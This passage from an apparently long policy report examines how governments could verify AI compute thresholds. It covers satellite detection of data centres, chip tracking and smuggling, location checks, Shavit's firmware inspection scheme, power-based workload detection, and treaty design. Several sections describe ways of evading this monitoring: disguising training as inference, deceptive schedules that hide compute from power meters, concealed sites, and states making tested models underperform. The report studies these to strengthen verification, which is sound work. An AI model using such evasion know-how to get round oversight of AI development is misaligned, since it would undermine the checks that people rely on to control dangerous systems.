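| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | About 0.1 MW | Something the size of a shipping container |

The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who explain that data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. They cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

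Very large sites can also be detected by their distinctive heat and by their transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, according to Scher and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Electricity records are less useful for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest sites in the table.

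A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and the site housing them would be slightly smaller than those satellites reliably find. But if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, competitors could match the result with 10^25 FLOP by the time the run finished. The same trend makes monitoring harder, because a capability that takes 100,000 chips running for a month today would take 10,000 a year from now and 1,000 the year after.

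These estimates assume that no one is hiding the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. A state could also generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that some naval reactors produce low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Satellites are therefore only one source of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine them with suppliers' documents, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites.

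### Finding chips through their owners

Governments can also track chips from the factory. Only a handful of companies make the essential parts and equipment for leading AI chips. TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could record each chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory, and then each change of owner.

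Without such a registry, Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch separately searched for large data centres, but not small sites, and located only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s working together could do 10^26 FLOP in three days. The unaccounted-for chips are probably spread among many owners, but the gap in the records is still large compared with the size of a single training run.

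Some of the missing chips have been smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

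Nvidia says the known diversion is insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $1 billion of smuggling in a quarter would amount to about 33,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China. But 33,000 H100s in one cluster could do 10^26 FLOP in about three months, which is enough for a very large training run.

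### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Timing a chip's replies to a server can help verify the chip's location. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that has disappeared.

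Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses these delays and other server data to judge whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5 per cent of Epoch's worldwide total. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

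The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected diversion. Infobae reports that the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips as location checks. Citing MIT Technology Review, Infobae says that signals are the hardest of these to evade and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found them the cheapest.

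In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the requirements as untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its new rule for neoclouds makes the association's objection less convincing.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies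 to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed any of the three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would do little to verify compliance with training thresholds. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original wording, which required location checks on chips "before" companies export them or transfer them abroad. That would leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips already abroad that never move again. The checks would show where a chip is but not what it is doing, and the act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate each advanced chip.

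### What cloud providers know

Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, how long the customer uses them, and how the chips are connected. Ansari rates these records as ready for use in monitoring. A provider could add up a customer's chip-hours and alert the authorities as the total approached a threshold, such as the 7 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP.

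Providers can also estimate what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that used data such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though no one was trying to disguise the work.

Checking customers' identities is technically simple, but each provider knows only its own customers. If a developer used several providers, none of them might notice that its total computing use had passed a threshold. The largest developers can also train models in their own data centres, where they would keep the records of their own use.

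The main reason for customer checks today is that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 17 November, the department said it would restrict chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese developers rent computing power.

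### Shavit's inspection scheme

Location and billing records cannot prove what a chip computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents the best-known plan for checking this. The plan is meant to work even between governments that don't trust each other, and without revealing a developer's data or model to the inspectors.

The plan starts with a directory of who owns every advanced chip. Each chip would run firmware, the low-level software that controls it. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, this monitoring firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. It would store a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it, and the owner would keep the full copy. Because the timing is random, the owner could not swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

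Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The chance that one chip provides evidence of a prohibited run is:

q = (chips used in the run / chips owned) × (chance that the chip saved a copy)

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to check about this many chips:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

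Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a copy from the run is then about 0.3 per cent, so inspectors need to check around 770 chips over the year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

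| Secret training run | Inspections per year, owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections per year, owner of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy saved before a run reaches the threshold is not evidence of a violation. Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Using Epoch's current count of about 20 million chips would double the estimate to roughly 470 inspectors, which still seems manageable.

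To help inspectors interpret each saved copy they found, the developer would provide a record of the training run it came from, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat only randomly chosen segments and check that the results nearly matched the record. They would do this on a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. If the record was genuine, they could use it to calculate the training compute or test the finished model for dangerous skills.

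This last step was the least developed part of the plan. Shavit acknowledged that researchers had already fooled earlier methods of this kind and left the design of a secure one to future work. The scheme also needs a way to distinguish AI training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until one exists, Shavit would exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored.

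The firmware is not ready either. Ansari says on-chip metering, a related idea in which chips count their own operations, still needs research. H100s already have counters for debugging, but these were not designed to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature. A project that started now would therefore become useful between about 2032 and 2034.

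### What power measurements can show

Much of the verification research of 2026 does not depend on trusting the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100. Their software classified five-second recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways. The software still detected at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of these methods, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

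*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. The software learned from reference recordings of a chip's permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if training gets into the reference recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely.

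Both experiments used a single chip, and the training they recorded was fine-tuning. They did not test reinforcement learning, which may look more like ordinary use because it involves so much text generation.

A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter could detect this pattern. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a data centre doing no training would trigger about three false alarms a day. With a full day of observation and a false-alarm rate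 of 0.1 per cent, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise found in the study.

In small-scale tests, that disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent, so a hidden run worth 10^25 FLOP would take about 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This may be the most encouraging result for monitoring, because anyone hiding a run would need more chips and more time, which would make it easier to find. But no one has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

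Power use is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. The energy each operation needs depends on the numbers being processed, their precision and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at the precision the operator had declared. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. A deceptive schedule that the researchers ran in practice hid 41 per cent.

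If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and had other restrictions in place, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, that would be the capacity of 5,900 chips, enough to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. If the result carries over from A100s to H100s, even the tightest version of this check could miss a training run of that size in such a cluster.

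Another idea is to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would store evidence of this traffic for later checks, but so far the device has only been designed in outline.

Koopmanschap and Barten still consider known sites the easier part of the problem. If every check on a chip's activity failed, inspectors could at least make sure the whole site was switched off, but they can't do that at a site they haven't found.

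### Why inference is harder to oversee

Training produces one finished model, so inspectors can in principle add up the compute that went into it. Inference consists of many separate requests and has no defined end. It can also run on slower links between chips than training, so an operator can spread it across many small sites. The 350 H100s in the earlier surveillance example would use only about 0.35 MW, far too little to detect by satellite.

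The purpose of inference is even harder to detect than its location. A model searching stolen messages does much the same arithmetic as one summarising business documents. The power-monitoring experiments above treat inference as permitted work, so a data centre used entirely for mass surveillance or cyber-attacks could pass their tests.

A cloud provider that handles the requests can also check who the customer is, look for suspicious patterns and block some uses. But examining individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than counting the chip-hours of a training run, and a provider may have to do it for millions of requests a day.

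*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, so inference oversight looks closer to deployment than on-chip metering does. The ratings measure only whether the technology exists, not whether it is reliable enough for regulation. They also assume a cooperative provider and users with limited skills. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls in the provider's own systems may remain. A second expert re-rated seven of the methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

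People can run open-weight models without going through the provider. Shavit's scheme has the same limitation, because copying a finished model leaves no trace on the chips that trained it. The number of chips a foreign state has is therefore probably the most useful thing an outside government can learn about that state's inference. That number limits how many messages the state could read or cyber-attacks it could attempt in a day, but it does not show whether the state is doing either.

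## What happens to a monitoring regime if the threshold is set wrongly?

If governments set a compute threshold too high, a developer can train a dangerous model without exceeding it, even if monitoring detects every violation. If they set it too low, they restrict harmless models and have to inspect many more sites. No one knows how much compute a given capability needs, so any threshold has some chance of missing a model with that capability, and that chance grows as training methods improve.

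### From uncertainty to a chance of failure

Suppose the best guess is that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is between 10^25 and 10^27. A threshold misses the capability if the requirement is below it. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is:

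chance of a miss = Φ((log T − log C + t × log r) / σ)

T is the threshold, C is today's best guess of the computing requirement, t is the number of years from now, r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP today, the expression in brackets is −1 and the chance of a miss is about 16 per cent. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the best guess after two years is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance of a miss rises to about 48 per cent.

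| Threshold (FLOP) | Chance of a miss today | After two years, r = 3 | After two years, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 10^25 | 16% | 48% | 84% |
| 10^24 | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| 10^23 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

These inputs are illustrative. The best guess matters a great deal at the start. Changing it to 10^25 would raise the chance of a miss from 16 to 50 per cent, and changing it to 10^27 would lower it to 2 per cent. For a rule meant to last, r matters most, because its effect grows every year. After two years, the chance of a miss is 27 per cent if r is 1.57, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, and 84 per cent if r is 10. The standard deviation hardly matters by then, since halving it gives 46 per cent and doubling it gives 49 per cent.

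Setting the threshold too high doesn't by itself cause disaster, because someone still has to train the model and use it. But better monitoring doesn't correct a badly placed threshold. Suppose a determined developer tries to build the capability and inspectors catch 90 per cent of illegal training runs. The developer succeeds if the capability requires less compute than the threshold (a 16 per cent chance) or if an illegal run escapes detection (a tenth of the other 84 per cent), so the total chance of success is 24 per cent. After two years at r = 3, that chance is 53 per cent, and perfect inspection would reduce it only to 48 per cent.

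Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but to keep the chance of a miss at 16 per cent, they would have to cut it from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP within two years. A month-long run of that size needs only about 1,100 H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point where a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to reach this point first, while tracking new chips and controlling known sites would remain feasible at lower thresholds.

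### MIRI's draft agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a much higher bar than the hacking and weapons capabilities discussed so far. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these rules:

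| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it on site, after the coalition has had access to the code and data |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that makes general AI training much cheaper or harder to monitor | Monitored or banned |

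MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses compute as its measure because developers can estimate it before training. MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build it with the methods available before the agreement. It therefore set the limit below the compute used for the leading models of 2025. A 10^24 FLOP training run cost around a million dollars, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

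The draft compares its limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The two limits are alike in legal form because each is a number that inspectors can check. But a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while a FLOP count only indirectly measures what a model can do.

The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. MIRI says 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The arithmetic is right if each chip does about 10^15 useful operations per second:

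16 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds × 730 days ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That speed is about half an H100's peak at 8-bit precision. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s used in earlier sections, the run would take five years, so MIRI's figure is cautious. At MIRI's speed, the same 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Someone who hid 1,600 chips could complete the banned run in the same time, at a site using roughly 2 megawatts. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

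The limits on research are meant to keep the relationship between compute and capability stable. In the example above, a 10^24 ban starts with a 2 per cent chance of a miss. That chance would stay the same if research stopped completely, but would rise to 65 per cent after five years if the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year. MIRI also worries about sudden jumps, and cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore restrict work on cheaper training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

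Inspectors would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number. But it also notes that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The threshold's effectiveness therefore depends on the research ban, which is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

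MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same numbers, but one of the draft's assumptions now looks doubtful. The draft mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models, which did not obviously seem dangerous in August 2025. It says that governments must also control inference once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI has since classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A test on a hardened simulated network is far from a global catastrophe, but a training ban adopted now would come too late to prevent this capability and could only make it harder for others to train new models that have it.

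### The costs of a misplaced limit

The main drawback of setting the limit too low is the loss of useful models. A 2024 ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have prevented Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in software so that its owners could fix them. The ban would also have kept attackers from getting a similar model, so the net effect on security is unclear. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but someone would have to decide which projects qualify.

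A low limit also requires more intrusive inspection. Under the draft, a company training a fairly small model would have to let foreign officials examine its code and data. Some critics have called tracking AI chips a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this description and cites a Washington insider's complaint that technology companies said enforcing even ordinary regulation would take a world dictatorship.

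The objection that monitoring would create a panopticon seems weak at MIRI's current limit of 16 H100s, since that many cost about $500,000 and few individuals own them. The objection gets stronger if the limit has to be lowered. MIRI warns that continued progress could eventually make home computers dangerous, and it says that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

Setting the limit too high could let someone train a dangerous model, which may be impossible to undo once others have copied the weights. A government can later raise a limit that proves too low. MIRI therefore recommends caution, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

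But overly strict limits can be hard to reverse too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry about creating a regulator that others could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They want measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. A training ban fails that test, though MIRI would reply that such measures can't prevent superintelligence.

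The worked example gives a rough way to compare the two errors. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 reduces the initial chance of a miss by about 14 percentage points. If someone would be sure to exploit a miss, the lower threshold is worthwhile as long as its extra burden is less than about 14 per cent of the harm a miss would cause. After two years at r = 3, the difference is 33 points, which would justify a much larger burden. People who expect a miss to lead to human extinction will accept almost any burden, while people who expect a costly but recoverable cyber-attack will not. Much of the disagreement about thresholds is therefore about the size of the harm, which better FLOP estimates can't settle.

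### Designs that tolerate error

Regular revision is the simplest safeguard. With annual reviews and r = 3, the chance of a miss in the example would rise from 16 per cent at the start to 30 per cent just before the first review. With r = 10, it would reach 50 per cent. Regulators could compensate by starting with a lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for r = 3.

Regulators would also need a way to choose the new threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given level of capability with less compute than any before it, regulators would lower the threshold, keeping a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This relies on developers reporting efficient models, and a developer that had found a method that needed much less compute would have good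 reason not to report it.

An AI threshold may be harder to revise than the supercomputer limits of the 1990s were. Officials kept raising those limits, which manufacturers welcomed. A threshold aimed at a fixed AI capability has to be lowered over time, and each reduction would cover more companies with an interest in opposing it.

Governments can also reduce the burden of a low threshold by requiring less of developers who cross it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval. Independent tests would inform the decision on release. If crossing the threshold leads only to tests, regulators can set it lower. At 10^23 FLOP, the chance of a miss in the example is 0.1 per cent today and 2 per cent after two years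 at r = 3. But the workload would be heavy, since hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by 2025, and the tests can miss a danger. Belfield also expected the threshold to rise over time so that it covered only a few models, which would give up the advantage of a low threshold.

A cap on compute stock does not depend on an estimate of how much training is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals, two of which would limit processing speed to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster at the lower cap would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. A cap also limits inference, unlike a training threshold. But a cap restricts harmless uses of the same chips, and the cluster could still do more each year as methods improve.

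A milder version limits how companies divide their compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of a rule that 80 per cent must go to serving customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. Inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart, which is hardest for reinforcement learning.

The last option is to put evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving an independent evaluator continuing access to the training process, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* compares this access to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company could notice a dangerous model trained with surprisingly little compute, or one that became dangerous in post-training.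 Evaluators can still be wrong, and they can assess only the companies that give them access.

Fist and colleagues would also set a capability threshold at the point where AI that automates AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded it, the government would offer the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. A false alarm would then do much less harm than one that led to a shutdown, but a company determined to continue might turn down the incentives.

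These designs work best together, because they fail in different ways. Regulators can use a low compute trigger to decide which known developers to examine, and evaluators can catch some of what the trigger misses. Only a limit on chips does much to constrain a developer that nobody has found, and even that limit depends on tracking the chips.

### What rival states would have to agree on

The United States and China could not rely on each other's test results, because each would suspect the other of hiding its best model or making it underperform. Each could test the other's models itself, but the tester would learn how those models work and might reveal its own secret tests. MIRI's draft would let the coalition's technical body request copies of monitored models. The two states may accept this for models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, but neither is likely to hand over its most capable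 model.

A compute limit is attractive to rivals because they can check it without seeing how a model performs. They would still need to agree on how to count operations and have a starting inventory of chips that both believe. The draft counts operations either as they are or converted to their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the figure by using less precise arithmetic. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* questions the label "trustless", which supporters of a similar plan use for such deals, because each side must still trust the declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the body that settles disputes.

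The draft deals with distrust between the United States and China by giving each a veto, but either could use it to block necessary measures. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both states approved it. Inspections of suspected secret sites also need consensus, so either state could block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would be suspicious and each state could still use its own intelligence services.

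The two states would also have to agree that there is enough time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to find out and restart. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower catches up faster if it starts cheating later. It could catch up in 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and in 5.7 months if it starts after two.

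A shorter response time requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the values that the two countries place on each outcome, so these dates are not forecasts. But the same problem would arise in any pause that let compute keep growing. Limits on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, should delay it.

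In this model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough at the start to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government worried about catastrophe might well pay more than Gan assumes.

NIPP (2026), published by an American defence-policy institute, rejects the whole approach, calling it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over the inputs to it. It adds that China is behind in important areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. The first objection is strong against treating a FLOP count as a measure of danger, but weaker against limiting chips, which are one of those inputs. The second gives the United States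 a reason to want limits that preserve its lead, while China would want limits that reduce it. Any threshold they agree on would therefore also settle part of their competition.

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They did not say which incidents would count or what information they would share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement, as reported, includes a compute or capability threshold.

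Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the talks the United States proposed before the September summit did not include export controls on chips, the hardware on which any compute limit would depend. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* identifies a more basic obstacle. Neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models, and each would need one before the two could agree on what counts as a dangerous result.
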